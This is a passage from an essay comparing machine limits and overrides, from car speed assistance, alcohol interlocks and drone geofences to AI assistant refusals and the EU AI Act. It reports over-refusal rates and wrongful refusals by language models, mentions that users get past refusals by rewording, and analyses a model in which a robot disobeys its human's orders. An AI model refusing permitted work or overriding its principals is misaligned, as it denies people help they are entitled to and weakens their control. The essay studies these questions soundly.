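One argument for the override is that drivers remain responsible for obeying the real limit, whatever the car displays. The override keeps authority and responsibility together, as airline captains want. Another argument is that the car is often wrong. To pass the EU's road test, it must have the correct limit for at least 90% of the distance, so a car that barely passes could have the wrong limit for 1,000 of the 10,000 km someone drives in a year. Without an override, it might hold the driver at 50 km/h on a road where everyone else is driving at 90.

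### Wrong at the moment the sign changes

Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, drove three cars for just over 4,500 miles and measured how accurately they identified speed limits. It calculated the share of the distance over which the cars displayed the correct limit, as the EU does, and the share of limit changes that they got right.

| Car | Correct by distance | Correct at limit changes |
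|---|---|---|
| MG ZS | 91.3% | 74.3% |
| Tesla Model Y | Nearly 98% | 82.6% |
| BMW i5 | 98.4% | 90.3% |

The gap arises because a car can identify the limit correctly for miles while it stays the same, then miss several changes in a single town. Accuracy at the changes matters more for error mitigation, because a driver is most likely to have the wrong limit in mind just after a sign he didn't notice, and the cars are also least accurate there.

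The EU's rules don't help much with this. They require a car to recognise a sign only if the sign is undamaged and uncovered, the view is clear for at least a second, and there is no fog or heavy rain. An attentive driver would usually see such a sign. Map data can replace a sign hidden by a bush, but only if it is up to date. Thatcham's chief engineer for driver assistance said the Tesla struggled in the countryside because its map data was worse there.

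Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests* reports that all three cars sometimes displayed limits that are not legal in the UK, including 5 and 100 mph. If a car's cruise control follows the displayed limit, such errors can make it brake or accelerate sharply. Thatcham's engineer blamed errors like these for drivers turning off intelligent speed assistance (ISA). Those drivers then lose its help when they miss a sign, just as pilots lost the protection of ground proximity systems when nuisance warnings led them to turn the systems off.

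### How much speeding is a mistake

A warning tells speeding drivers the limit, whether they missed the sign or read it and sped anyway. Those who missed it will normally slow down, while those who read it may well carry on. Drivers' responses to the warning are therefore some evidence of how much speeding is accidental.

EU law requires manufacturers to report how much people drive with intelligent speed assistance (ISA) on or off, and how much they drive while observing or overriding the limit it displays. Overrides are an imperfect measure of deliberate speeding, because drivers also override ISA when it misreads a sign, and habitual speeders who have switched it off never have to override it.

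*Intelligent Speed Adaptation* (Carsten and Tate, 2005) gives a rough estimate of how many crashes Britain would avoid if every vehicle had a system using fixed speed limits. An advisory version would only display the limit, a voluntary version would restrict the car when the driver allowed it, and a mandatory version would make speeding impossible.

| Version | Fewer injury crashes | Fewer fatal crashes |
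|---|---|---|
| Advisory | 10% | 18% |
| Voluntary | 10% | 19% |
| Mandatory | 20% | 37% |

On these figures, telling drivers the limit would provide about half the benefit of forcing them to keep to it. Error mitigation probably accounts for at most that half, because some people who slow down after a warning already knew the limit and only want the beeping to stop. The other half would come from drivers who know the limit and would exceed it if they could. These are predictions from a model, so the estimate can't be more precise than "up to about half".

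Carsten's team at the University of Leeds later ran field trials in which 79 people drove cars with a speed limiter they could override. The limiter reduced speeding, but the drivers whose safety stood to improve most, such as young men and people who intended to speed, tended to override it more. An overridable limiter works well for people who speed by mistake but leaves much of the danger from deliberate speeders in place.

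### Limiters for convicted drivers

American states have taken almost the opposite approach to the EU. They have passed laws that put hard limits on a small number of drivers, those with a record of extreme or repeated speeding. California's legislature did pass a bill to put ISA in every new car, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, according to BGR's *Multiple US States Are Considering Mandating Speed-Limiting Devices* (2026).

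By the end of the 2026 legislative session, Families for Safe Streets counted nine jurisdictions with such laws: the District of Columbia, Virginia, Washington, Arizona, Georgia, Hawaii, Illinois, Maryland and New York. Virginia's programme began on 1 July 2026 and was the first to operate statewide. Washington has passed its law, but its programme does not start until January 2029.

Accounts of the Virginia law differ on how much choice it gives the judge. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that courts must order a limiter for anyone convicted of reckless driving at more than 100 mph. AutoGuide's *Virginia's New Law Can Put Speed Limiting Devices In Your Personal Car* reports that judges may order a limiter instead of suspending a licence.

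For a driver who would obey a licence suspension, a limiter is less restrictive because they can still drive to work. But Governing mentions research suggesting that 75% of people with suspended licences drive anyway. A limiter would restrict these people more than a suspension does, which is much of why it appeals to safety campaigners.

As an unusual compromise, Washington's law will let drivers override the limiter three times a month, according to Land Line, a magazine for truckers. This would let a driver speed up to get out of danger without letting him speed to work every day. A limited number of overrides suits any action that people occasionally need and often misuse.

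Very little of these limiters' effect is likely to be error mitigation. A careful driver can miss one sign, but after several tickets he knows that he often speeds. New York's law applies to vehicles with at least 16 camera violations in a year, and the campaigners expect it to cover roughly 10,000 drivers annually. Some of those drivers may be chronically inattentive and glad of the help, but most have presumably decided that the fines are worth paying.

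### What a finding of fault changes

Mill would have understood the reason for treating these drivers differently. In *On Liberty* he opposed laws against drunkenness in general, but thought the state could justly put a special restriction on a man it had convicted of violence while drunk. The conviction shows that this man's drinking endangers others, so the state is no longer guessing. He has also had a hearing, and he could have avoided the restriction by behaving differently.

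New York's rule gives weaker grounds for a limiter than a conviction for reckless driving does, because a speed camera identifies only the car, and the ticketed person may not be its only driver. A limiter on a family car also restricts a spouse who has never had a ticket.

A limit imposed only after a finding of fault can't protect the first victim. Most drunk drivers in fatal crashes have no recent conviction, so a programme for convicted drivers can't prevent most of those deaths. A universal limit could, but it has to be far more accurate, because nearly everyone it applies to has done nothing wrong. Envelope protection is acceptable as a universal limit because pilots hardly ever encounter it on ordinary flights.

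### Alcohol interlocks

An alcohol interlock is a breath tester connected to a car's ignition that prevents the engine from starting if it detects too much alcohol on the driver's breath. It is a hard limit on the driver, although he can still borrow another car. Many American courts order interlocks for convicted drunk drivers. The EU requires manufacturers to make new cars easy to fit with one but doesn't specify who must have it.

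NHTSA calls interlocks "proven effective" at preventing drunk driving by people with previous convictions. Elder, Voas and colleagues (2011) reviewed 15 studies and found that re-arrests for drunk driving were a median of 67% lower than in comparison groups while the device was in the car. After its removal, re-arrests returned to about the same level as in those groups.

The interlock probably caused most of the difference between offenders who accept one and those who refuse, because the difference disappears after the device comes out. Offenders who accept may be more careful people, which could make the device look better than it is, but more careful people should stay more careful without it.

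The same pattern suggests that the interlock restrains people more than it teaches them. If most offenders had just misjudged how much they could drink, months of breath readings should have corrected them. Some failed tests do reflect real errors, as when a driver feels fine at seven in the morning after drinking late the night before and would be glad to learn that he isn't.

A man who has had six pints and knows it is harder to classify. The endorsement test requires him to be fully attentive, which a drunk man isn't. Asked at noon, he might agree that nobody should let him drive at midnight. But the test also requires him to keep his own appetite for risk, and if he drives drunk every weekend, regrets it every Monday and does nothing about it, that is some evidence about his appetite. Offenders who wanted the restraint could also ask to keep the interlock after the court order ended,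 but re-arrests return to their old level, which suggests that few do.

Alcohol impairs the judgement people use to decide whether to drive, so error mitigation probably accounts for a larger share of an alcohol interlock's effect than of a court-ordered speed limiter's. Re-arrest figures can't be used to calculate that share, because arrest records don't include what the driver believed about his own condition.

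### Detecting drunk drivers in every new car

In 2021 Congress told NHTSA to require something like an interlock in all new passenger cars, but without the breath tube. Under Section 24220 of the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act, the technology must monitor driving for signs of possible impairment, measure blood alcohol, or do both. It must work "passively", which NHTSA takes to mean without direct action by the car's occupants. If it detects impairment or too much alcohol, it must be able to "prevent or limit motor vehicle operation".

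The law set a November 2024 deadline for the final rule and allowed an extension of up to three years. NHTSA had not issued the rule by February 2026 and had given no date for it. No car in production can passively measure whether a driver is over the limit. Consumer Reports (2026) confirms that 2027 models will not be required to have detection.

Accuracy is the main obstacle. Americans make an estimated 227 billion car trips a year, and NHTSA cites an estimate of 127 million episodes of drunk driving in 2020. The agency warns that a detector with 99.9% accuracy could still be wrong in "millions to tens of millions" of cases a year. That looks too low, because an error on one trip in a thousand would mean 227 million errors, or about one a year for every licensed driver. If the detector were equally accurate with drunk and sober drivers, it would stop about 127 million drunk trips and 227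 million sober ones, so nearly two-thirds of its interventions would be false.

A finding of fault greatly improves those odds because it picks out drivers who are much more likely to be drunk. Suppose a court ordered the same detector for people who drive drunk on one trip in 50. In 1,000 trips, it would stop nearly all of the 20 drunk ones and about one of the 980 sober ones, so roughly 95% of its interventions would be correct.

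A detector also needs a sensible response when it finds impairment during a journey. Preventing a parked car from starting is fairly safe, but NHTSA points out that stopping a moving car in its lane could have serious unintended consequences.

Opponents call the requirement a "kill switch". On 22 January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 268 to 164 against an amendment by Representative Thomas Massie to cut off money for the requirement, according to Hoodline's *D.C. Pushes Car Kill Switch Plan That Could Stop You From Driving* (2026). A separate bill to repeal it was still in committee when CBT News reported on the bill in *Controversial kill switch mandate lives on*.

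The name is partly accurate, because the law does call for equipment that can keep a car from moving. A false reading could leave a sober person unable to drive away from a wildfire or a violent partner. But the definition describes a system that acts on what it detects about the driver, and it contains no provision for the police or any other official to shut the car down from outside.

Blaze Media, a conservative outlet, makes a better argument: remote shutdown may not be possible today, but once every car has the monitoring hardware, extending its use becomes a political decision. Pettit would recognise this worry, because drivers would then depend on officials choosing not to use a power the equipment made possible. Congress could answer much of the objection by requiring the data to stay in the car and banning remote commands. The EU similarly barred ISA from recording speeding incidents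 beyond what the system needs to function or other vehicle laws require.

Whether such a detector mostly mitigated errors would depend first on its false alarms. At 99.9% accuracy, most of the people it stopped would have made no error. Among those it stopped correctly, some would have misjudged their condition and others would have known it. The universal version should catch more people who misjudge their condition than an interlock does, because it would include those who rarely drive after drinking and have no practice at judging the effect.

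### DJI takes down its fences

In 2013 the Chinese company DJI, the largest drone maker, voluntarily began using satellite positioning to keep its drones out of areas around places such as airports and prisons, a method called geofencing. From 13 January 2025, an update in the United States turned these no-fly zones into "enhanced warning zones", where the app displays an alert but the pilot can dismiss it and fly on.

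DJI (2025) argued that the rules had caught up with the technology. Drones were new and regulation was sparse when it built the fences, but authorities had since published official maps of restricted areas and required Remote ID, a radio signal that identifies a drone in flight and makes its operator easier to find. DJI also wanted to return control to operators, who bear the final responsibility. It had made the same change in several European countries a year earlier, and according to Tom's Guide's *DJI will stop restricting its drones from flying over sensitive areas*, it had seen "no evidence of increased risk" there.

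The Watch's *Drones pose increasing risk to airliners near major U.S. airports* reports that Adam Welsh, DJI's head of global policy, also mentioned the work of managing requests from authorised users. A firefighter or surveyor with permission to fly inside a zone had to get DJI to unlock it. The fence was blocking these users by mistake, so Welsh was partly complaining about false interventions.

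Brendan Schulman, who once held a senior policy job at DJI, was among the critics quoted in Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones*, and he was most concerned about pilots who know little about airspace restrictions. Commercial UAV News' *Understanding and Contextualizing the DJI Drones GEO System Updates* questions whether Remote ID can replace the geofences, because some versions have technical limits and many older drones probably don't comply. Even when Remote ID works, it mostly helps the authorities after a drone has entered a restricted zone. The FAA fined several operators in 2025 and suspended or revoked some licences, but such penalties can't stop a drone that is already in an airliner's path.

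Four days before the change, a DJI drone hit a firefighting aircraft over the Palisades Fire in Los Angeles and damaged its wing. The collision is poor evidence against removing the fences, because they were still in place. Hunterbrook's *China’s DJI, World’s Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights Over Airports* quotes a trade site as explaining that fences around temporary zones work only when the drone has a live connection. The operator later pleaded guilty and admitted losing sight of the drone, according to Straight Arrow News' *Drones linked to most near midair collisions at 30 US airports*.

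The FAA's counts of drone sightings near airports do not show a lasting increase. The figures for 2025 and 2026 come from Airspace Watch's *Q3 2025 UAS Trends* (2025) and Magill's *FAA Data Shows Drone Sightings Near Airports Nearly Doubled in Second Quarter* (2026). The figure for early 2024 follows from the 25.6% rise that Airspace Watch reports.

| Quarter | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
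| January to March | About 327 | 411 | 320 |
| April to June | – | 617 | 601 |

Reports rose in the quarter when DJI removed its geofences, but a year later they were slightly below the 2024 level. They nearly doubled from the first quarter of 2026 to the second. Part of that rise is probably seasonal, since reports also rose by about half between the same quarters of 2025.

This is weak reassurance. Reported sightings can be mistaken and can involve drones of any make, and most drones that stray into a zone probably go unnoticed. DJI's change took effect gradually because each operator had to install the update, and American restrictions on Chinese drones may have reduced the number in the air.

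ASSURE, a university research group that works for the FAA, tracked drones through their Remote ID signals and warned that removing the fences raised safety concerns. DroneXL (2026) reports that the group found 58% of flights in mapped areas of controlled airspace exceeded the local altitude limit. That is a lot of rule-breaking, deliberate or not, but we can't tell from the percentage alone what the fences had prevented, because a fence that keeps drones out of an area doesn't stop them from flying too high where they are allowed.

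Of the limits in this group, DJI's fence was the easiest to justify as error mitigation. The company said it had built the system to stop people from "unintentionally flying in restricted airspace", and the fence couldn't stop somebody determined to enter a zone, who could use another maker's drone. A warning should keep much of that benefit because it tells pilots about an airport they didn't know was there. It will fail with pilots who dismiss alerts without reading them, as the Citigroup trader did. DJI could have kept more of the protection by retaining the hard limit close to runways, where a mistake can bring down an airliner and few hobbyists have a good reason to fly.

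## When the machine must guess what the person wants

DJI's fence compared a drone's position with a line on a map, and the A320's envelope protection compares the angle of attack with a fixed maximum. A sensor can measure both quantities. An AI assistant has no such quantity to check when somebody asks how to ignite fireworks from a distance. The safety of a full answer depends on what the person plans to do with it, which the request may not reveal.

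Engineers train this kind of limit into a model instead of writing it by hand. They give the model many sample requests along with the responses they want, and training adjusts the model until it treats new requests similarly. The finished limit is spread across the numbers inside the model, so no single number is a threshold that anyone could look up.

The resulting boundary can depend on how a request is worded. In the OpenAI paper *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues gave the company's o3 model two requests for the same electrical details of a firework igniter. The model answered in full when the request read like an engineering exercise, but refused when it began "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance". A user could discover this boundary only by having a request refused, whereas a pilot can learn the A320's bank limit from a manual.

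An angle-of-attack sensor gives wrong readings because it has frozen or broken, while a learned model's errors come from the examples it learned from. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", a question about stopping a computer program. Because the question resembles a violent request, stronger training against violent requests can make a model refuse it too. An error rate measured on one collection of requests may not hold for people who phrase things differently.

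A machine that guesses what people want can also treat similar people differently. Envelope protection applies the same bank limit to every pilot, but *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) found that mentioning legal authority can make small language models more likely to refuse. It also cites a cybersecurity study in which explicit authorization had the same effect. One possible explanation is that people who want harmful help often claim to be authorized, so the models learned to treat the claim as a sign of harmful intent. If so, explaining who she is would make an honest court clerk more likely to be refused.

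Users can often get past a refusal by rewording the request, so what looks like a hard limit is partly a soft one, though nobody designed it that way. An honest user may give up after one refusal, while someone determined to cause harm tries many wordings.

### Three reasons to refuse

An assistant may refuse a request because the user is mistaken, because he may harm himself, or because he may harm others, but only refusing for the first reason is error mitigation.

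Suppose a user tells an assistant with access to his computer to delete a folder of old drafts, but the folder contains the only copy of his thesis. He would be glad if the assistant refused. Asking him first would be better still, and it would not be an automated limit. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for the company's newest flagship model, describes the model as asking questions when the answer could change the outcome and waiting for the user on consequential decisions.

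Refusing to answer a question is a poor way to correct a mistake. Someone who asks whether two cleaning products are dangerous together may be about to mix them and needs the answer. Such refusals mostly make sense as protection against deliberate harm.

When a user knowingly risks only his own health, refusing to help him is paternalism. Developers' published rules mostly favour the user here. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, has the assistant point out a likely mistake but respect the user's final decision. Under the constitution Anthropic published in January 2026, its Claude models should generally favour a person's autonomy when a legal activity endangers only that person.

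Children are an exception, as they were for Mill. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model applies stricter limits on subjects such as eating disorders and dangerous challenges when a user is "known or predicted to be under 18". Because predictions can be wrong, some adults will presumably get the limits meant for minors.

A user's autonomy is a much weaker argument against refusing when he may harm others. A burglar who asks how to open a particular lock isn't mistaken about anything, and he would reject the refusal. But a locksmith might ask the same question, and refusing him would be a false intervention.

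### Counting wrongful refusals

Researchers call the refusal of harmless requests over-refusal and measure it with collections of requests that look harmful but aren't. Two widely used ones are XSTest, with 250 handwritten prompts, and OR-Bench, with 80,000 prompts in ten categories. In a typical calculation, *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) tested its models on 962 prompts from OR-Bench and 214 from XSTest, and used another model to label each reply as a direct answer, a direct refusal or an indirect refusal. The over-refusal rate is the share of prompts that received either kind of refusal.

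Recent models make few such errors on these older written tests. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, on 7,664 prompts from ten public collections and found the classic over-refusal tests "close to saturated".

Models that take spoken requests do much worse. In *AOR-Bench* (2026), Qwen3-Omni refused 48.80% of harmless queries and MiMo-V2-Omni refused 45.40%. The average refusal rate fell for every model when the researchers added a written description of the background. It also changed with the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, so no model has a single error rate that a buyer could look up.

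The researchers chose queries that were likely to cause a refusal, so these figures don't mean that a user of Qwen3-Omni will meet one half the time. A simple count also ignores how bad each refusal is. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) uses a five-point scale. A full answer scores 1, partial help or a safe alternative scores 2, and a reply that scolds the user or refuses even safe related requests scores 5.

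Both methods work only if the researchers know that a request is harmless. They can't know this about the locksmith's question, because the same words are harmless from one person and dangerous from another.

### OpenAI's move to safe completions

OpenAI tried to avoid that problem with GPT-5 in August 2025. It had trained its earlier models to comply with acceptable requests and refuse the rest. Yuan and colleagues instead trained GPT-5 to respond based on whether its own answer would be safe, an approach they call safe completions. The model can answer fully, give general guidance without the dangerous details, or decline with an explanation and an alternative.

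During training, a scoring system rates each answer from 0 to 1 for safety (s) and for helpfulness (h), and the model's reward is h × s. With made-up scores for the firework request, complete instructions might be perfectly helpful but seriously unsafe, so they get 1 × 0 = 0. A bare refusal is safe but nearly useless, and gets perhaps 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. An overview that directs the user to the relevant safety standards might get 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so training pushes the model towards the overview.

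Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use. GPT-5 gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on requests that could be innocent or harmful and by 10 on malicious ones. GPT-5 is also stronger than o3 in other ways, so the researchers trained two more models that differed only in training method. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's safety policy, compared both pairs of models on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour.

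| Comparison | Answers rated safe | Judged the more helpful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Matched model, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Matched model, safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 (refusal training) | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 (safe completions) | 90% | 56% |

The remaining failures were also milder. On 620 prompts related to biological weapons, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers could cause moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

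OpenAI was testing its own product, but the comparison between matched models is fairly convincing evidence that the training method caused much of the gain in helpfulness. On malicious requests, the matched model's helpfulness rose by more than one point on a four-point scale, but this gain is less impressive. An automatic grader gave 1 to a bare refusal and 2 to general safety advice that didn't help with the user's task, so part of the increase may just come from adding such advice to refusals.

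The new method also withholds information from honest users. GPT-5 withheld the igniter's figures even when the request read like an engineering exercise, and suggested standards and manufacturers' data sheets instead. A licensed firework technician could have gotten the figures from o3. When the model is trained by judging its answers, similar people are treated more consistently, but in this case that means all of them are restricted.

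### A limit that depends on who is asking

The technician would be better off if he could prove who he is. OpenAI is trying something like this for cybersecurity with GPT-6 Astra, which it released on 3 September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

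The public version will review code for weaknesses and help fix them, but it refuses to write a proof-of-concept exploit, a working demonstration that an attacker could use a flaw. Security professionals routinely write these exploits to show which flaws are urgent. OpenAI initially gave only a small group of testers access for such work and planned to extend it through Daybreak, its programme for approved defenders.

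OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) says that the company checks Daybreak users' identities, has them legally attest to what they will do, restricts permitted uses and monitors their accounts. On OpenAI's own test of advanced cyber requests, the previous flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5%. With the first tier of approved access, which removes the outer filters, it completed 2.0%. The second tier offers a separately trained model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, which completed 95.0%. Approval alone therefore made almost no difference, because most refusals came from the model's training.

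OpenAI also adjusts the limit in the other direction. For accounts that it assesses as higher risk, Astra refuses a broader range of requests.

Restricting who can get exploits is not error mitigation, because professionals and criminals both know what they are asking for. The restriction is justified by the safety of everyone whose computers the criminals might attack. Vetting reduces the burden on honest users because it sorts people into groups in which the same request suggests different intentions, just as knowing about a driver's past conviction makes a drunk-driving detector more accurate.

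DJI gave up a similar arrangement partly because handling requests took work. OpenAI has a stronger reason to keep handling them, because a vetted user is also a customer. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI regards sales to cyber defenders as a critical source of revenue. A skilled amateur or a small firm may find it harder to get approval. A dishonest employee at an approved company has the same advantage as a hostile pilot who knows the code.

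Astra can also interrupt people who have asked for nothing dangerous, because a separate monitor checks whether the model itself is doing something unauthorized. OpenAI warns that this can stop legitimate work, including work with no obvious link to security. In ChatGPT, the user may be able to review the action and continue, so the monitor is a soft limit there. If a company runs the model through its own software, the task stops.

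### When a disobedient robot does better

A machine that guesses what people want can also serve them better than one that obeys. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, worked out when this happens. In their model, a human repeatedly orders a robot to act, and the robot decides whether to comply. Both want the same outcome. The human knows her own preferences but sometimes gives a bad order, while the robot has to infer them from her orders.

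Each action has features, such as speed and comfort, and its value is the sum of those features weighted by how much the human cares about each. The probability that she orders an action is proportional to exp(value/β), so she is more likely to order better actions. If β is close to zero, she nearly always orders the best action, and as β grows, her orders become more random.

Milli and colleagues prove that if the robot's model of the human is right, acting on its best estimate of her preferences is on average at least as good as obeying every order. The two are equally good only if she never errs. The more she errs, the more the robot can eventually gain by disobeying, but it learns her preferences more slowly because her orders are less informative.

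Suppose a self-driving car can take a passenger to work by the motorway or by a back road. One road is worth 1 to him and the other is worth 0, but the car doesn't know which is which. He is sleepy in the mornings and orders the wrong road 20% of the time, which corresponds to a β of about 0.72.

On Monday he orders the motorway. The car now estimates an 80% probability that he prefers the motorway, so it obeys. He orders the motorway again on Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday, then orders the back road on Friday. Each motorway order multiplies the odds that he prefers the motorway by four, and Friday's order divides them by four, which leaves odds of 64 to 1. The car therefore takes the motorway on Friday. If he does prefer it and Friday's order was a slip, the car scores 5 for the week, compared with 4 if it had obeyed. In that case, he would endorse the intervention once he was fully awake.

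Now suppose he is never sleepy and never makes mistakes. He takes the back road on Fridays because he drives his daughter to school that day. The car's model cannot represent a daughter, so the car again treats the order as a slip and takes the motorway. This time the obedient car scores 5 and the disobedient one 4. The passenger gave the same five orders in both weeks, so the car could not have used them to tell the two cases apart.

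Milli and colleagues found the same reversal in simulations. A robot whose model lacked features the human cared about obeyed too rarely, and could do worse than one that always obeyed. A robot whose model had extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than it needed to, but still did better than one that always obeyed. If the car's model also included the weather and the day of the week, the car would have more possible explanations for an unusual order and would take longer to dismiss the order as a mistake.

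They suggest a check for missing features. The robot obeys for a trial period, then tests whether its model can explain each order taken alone. If it often can't, the model is probably missing a feature, and the robot should keep obeying. The check wouldn't help the passenger, though, because his Friday order, taken alone, makes sense for somebody who likes back roads.

For now, Milli and colleagues advise designers to make such machines err on the side of obedience. A real car could also ask him whether he meant the back road, though their model doesn't include that option. Billings wanted cockpit computers to check unusual commands with the pilot in the same way.

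This result can't justify most refusals by AI assistants because it assumes that the human and the machine want the same outcome. That assumption holds when the user is mistaken, but not when he wants to break into somebody's computer. The point about missing features applies more widely. An assistant that doesn't know a user's job lacks a fact that would explain many alarming questions from nurses, locksmiths and firework technicians.

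### The power to override in European law

The European Union's AI Act deals with wrong guesses partly by letting people override them. Article 14 covers high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Providers will have to design these systems so that the people who oversee them can understand their limits, disregard or reverse their output in any particular situation, and halt them safely with a stop button or something similar. The article requires this only as far as is appropriate and proportionate, so it doesn't ban hard limits outright.

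Article 14 of the EU AI Act lets the overseer override the system, but the overseer often isn't the person the system restricts. A recruiter can set aside the software's rejection of an applicant, but the applicant can't. The article also doesn't help someone whose request an ordinary chat assistant has refused, because it covers only high-risk uses and general conversation normally isn't one.

The A320's envelope protection probably wouldn't count as AI under the Act, because its recitals exclude software that follows rules written entirely by people. A learned system that did the same job could count. This distinction makes some sense because regulators can inspect a written threshold before they approve it, while a learned boundary may have unexpected effects after approval.

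Article 14 doesn't apply directly to aircraft either. The Act leaves it to aviation law to take the high-risk requirements into account, and EASA has responded by proposing detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. These would classify systems by their level of authority, as the agency explained in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, and by their effect on safety.

EASA's broader plan has four levels. At Level 0 the AI only processes information, and at Level 1 it assists a person who makes every decision. At Level 2 it can choose and take actions itself, but the person can override it. In a notice on its latest draft guidance, EASA (2026) extends the plan to Level 3, "advanced automation", where the human user may be remote or absent. Comments on the draft closed on 12 August 2026.

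In a paper for the International Civil Aviation Organization, EASA also argues that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. The passenger in the self-driving car was in the loop because he gave the car an order every morning, but it did not follow the order that mattered.

A learned limit as firm as the A320's would be hard to place in this scheme. The pilot would be present and flying, which doesn't fit Level 3, but he couldn't override the limit when it acted, which doesn't fit Level 2. EASA has approved fixed hard limits because engineers could state in advance exactly where they lay. A manufacturer that replaced the fixed number with a guess about the pilot's intentions would find it much harder to justify denying him an override.

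## How to weigh harm prevented against choice removed

Whether a limit should have an override depends on how often the machine is wrong, how often the person is wrong, and how serious each mistake is. In *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, Inagaki and Sheridan (2012) built a small probability model of such mistakes, with the example of a car that can warn, resist or overrule its driver.

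### A computer that can be wrong twice

Suppose a driver is about to change lanes while a faster car approaches from behind in the next lane. To help him, his car's computer must recognise that he means to change lanes, for example from his repeated glances at the side mirror, and that the other lane isn't clear, and it can fail at either task.

Let m be the probability that the computer detects a lane change, and r the probability that it classifies an unsafe one as unsafe. Let w be the share of drivers who abandon the lane change after a warning, and b the share who abandon it when the steering wheel stiffens. Inagaki and Sheridan assume that detection and classification errors are independent, so the probabilities multiply. Their formulas for the probability of preventing the crash are below in simplified notation, with invented numbers in the last column.

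| Response | Probability of preventing the crash | If m = 0.97, r = 0.98, w = 0.5 and b = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | m × r × w | 48% |
| Soft limit (the wheel stiffens) | m × r × b | 67% |
| Hard limit (the car ignores the steering for a while) | m × r | 95% |

A hard limit always does at least as well as a warning or a soft limit, because w and b can't be greater than 1. The hard limit depends only on the computer, while the other two also depend on the driver complying.

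If the lane is clear, the computer intervenes wrongly with probability m × x, where x is the probability that it misclassifies a safe lane change as unsafe. This probability is the same for all three responses, but the consequences differ. A wrong warning is annoying, and a stiff wheel takes an extra push. Under a hard limit, the driver loses the gap whatever he does, so the hard limit does the most harm when the computer is wrong, although it also prevents the most crashes.

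Reducing x is difficult. Inagaki and Sheridan point out that engineers tend to prefer false alarms to missed dangers, and that no single threshold suits both cautious and bold drivers. The computer's wrong guesses about a driver's intention matter less, because if he never meant to change lanes, he doesn't steer and so never feels the block. An unnecessary warning would still annoy him.

An automatic braking system checks the traffic first and then the driver. It can easily detect whether he is pressing the brake, so most of its mistakes are about the traffic. If it brakes for a danger that isn't there, the car may be hit from behind. It can make fewer of these mistakes by waiting for more information, and like Auto GCAS with its nuisance budget, it can wait longer than a warning system can.

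The model counts every blocked unsafe lane change as an accident prevented, but a driver may swerve towards an occupied lane to avoid hitting a child in his own, and sideswiping a car may then be his best option.

### The lane change drivers wanted to keep

Inagaki and two colleagues had earlier compared warnings with automatic action in a driving simulator, where the computer never misjudged the traffic or the driver. Warnings prevented fewer accidents because drivers sometimes ignored them. Drivers readily accepted automatic braking, but they did not fully accept a hard block on changing lanes, even though it also prevented more accidents than a warning.

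There were no false interventions, so those can't explain their reluctance. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people accept a machine that does what they failed to do, but resist one that blocks what they are trying to do. What the driver can see may also matter, because when a car brakes for him the reason is in front of him, but when it blocks his steering he may not have noticed the car behind.

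This result does not mean that the block fails the endorsement test. Hardly anyone who knew about the faster car would want to pull out in front of it, so an informed driver would accept the block. The drivers in the simulator were judging the experience of losing control. Manufacturers have to care about that too, because annoyed drivers switch safety systems off.

Inagaki and Sheridan propose letting the machine take authority from the driver and letting the driver take it back, as with a soft limit. Inagaki had already noted in *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent ‘Erroneous’ Behaviour* (2011) that drivers sometimes prefer soft limits, even though these may let some errors through.

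### Putting costs on both mistakes

These formulas give probabilities but not how bad each outcome would be, so they aren't enough to decide whether a hard limit is worth having. The following unpublished extension adds severity, using invented numbers for illustration.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Share of attempted lane changes that are unsafe | 0.001 |
| d | Share of unsafe attempts that the computer detects (m × r) | 0.95 |
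| f | Share of safe attempts that it wrongly opposes (m × x) | 0.001 |
| b | Share of drivers who desist under a soft limit | 0.7 |
| H | Harm from an unsafe attempt that goes ahead | 1,000 |
| L | Loss from wrongly blocking a safe attempt | Varies |
| c | Cost of wrongly resisting a safe attempt | 10 |

Compared with having no limit at all, the average net benefit per attempt is:

- Hard limit: pdH − (1 − p)fL
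- Soft limit: pdbH − (1 − p)fc

| Loss from a wrong block (L) | Hard limit | Soft limit |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| 295 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 500 | 0.45 | 0.66 |
| 1,000 | −0.05 | 0.66 |

With these numbers, the hard limit is better than the soft limit as long as L, the harm done by a wrong block, is below about 295, or about 30% of the harm of the crash it is meant to prevent. Above about 950, the hard limit is worse than no limit. For a car on a motorway, a wrong block usually means a missed exit, so L is small. For an aircraft near the ground, L can be as large as H, because a wrong intervention can itself cause a crash, as MCAS did.

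In a million attempts, the computer would correctly oppose 950 unsafe lane changes and wrongly oppose 999 safe ones. Slightly more than half of its interventions would be mistakes, even though it is wrong about only one safe attempt in 1,000. The hard limit can still be worthwhile, because each crash does much more harm than a missed gap.

More generally, a hard limit beats a soft one when

L − c < (odds that an intervention is correct) × (1 − b) × H.

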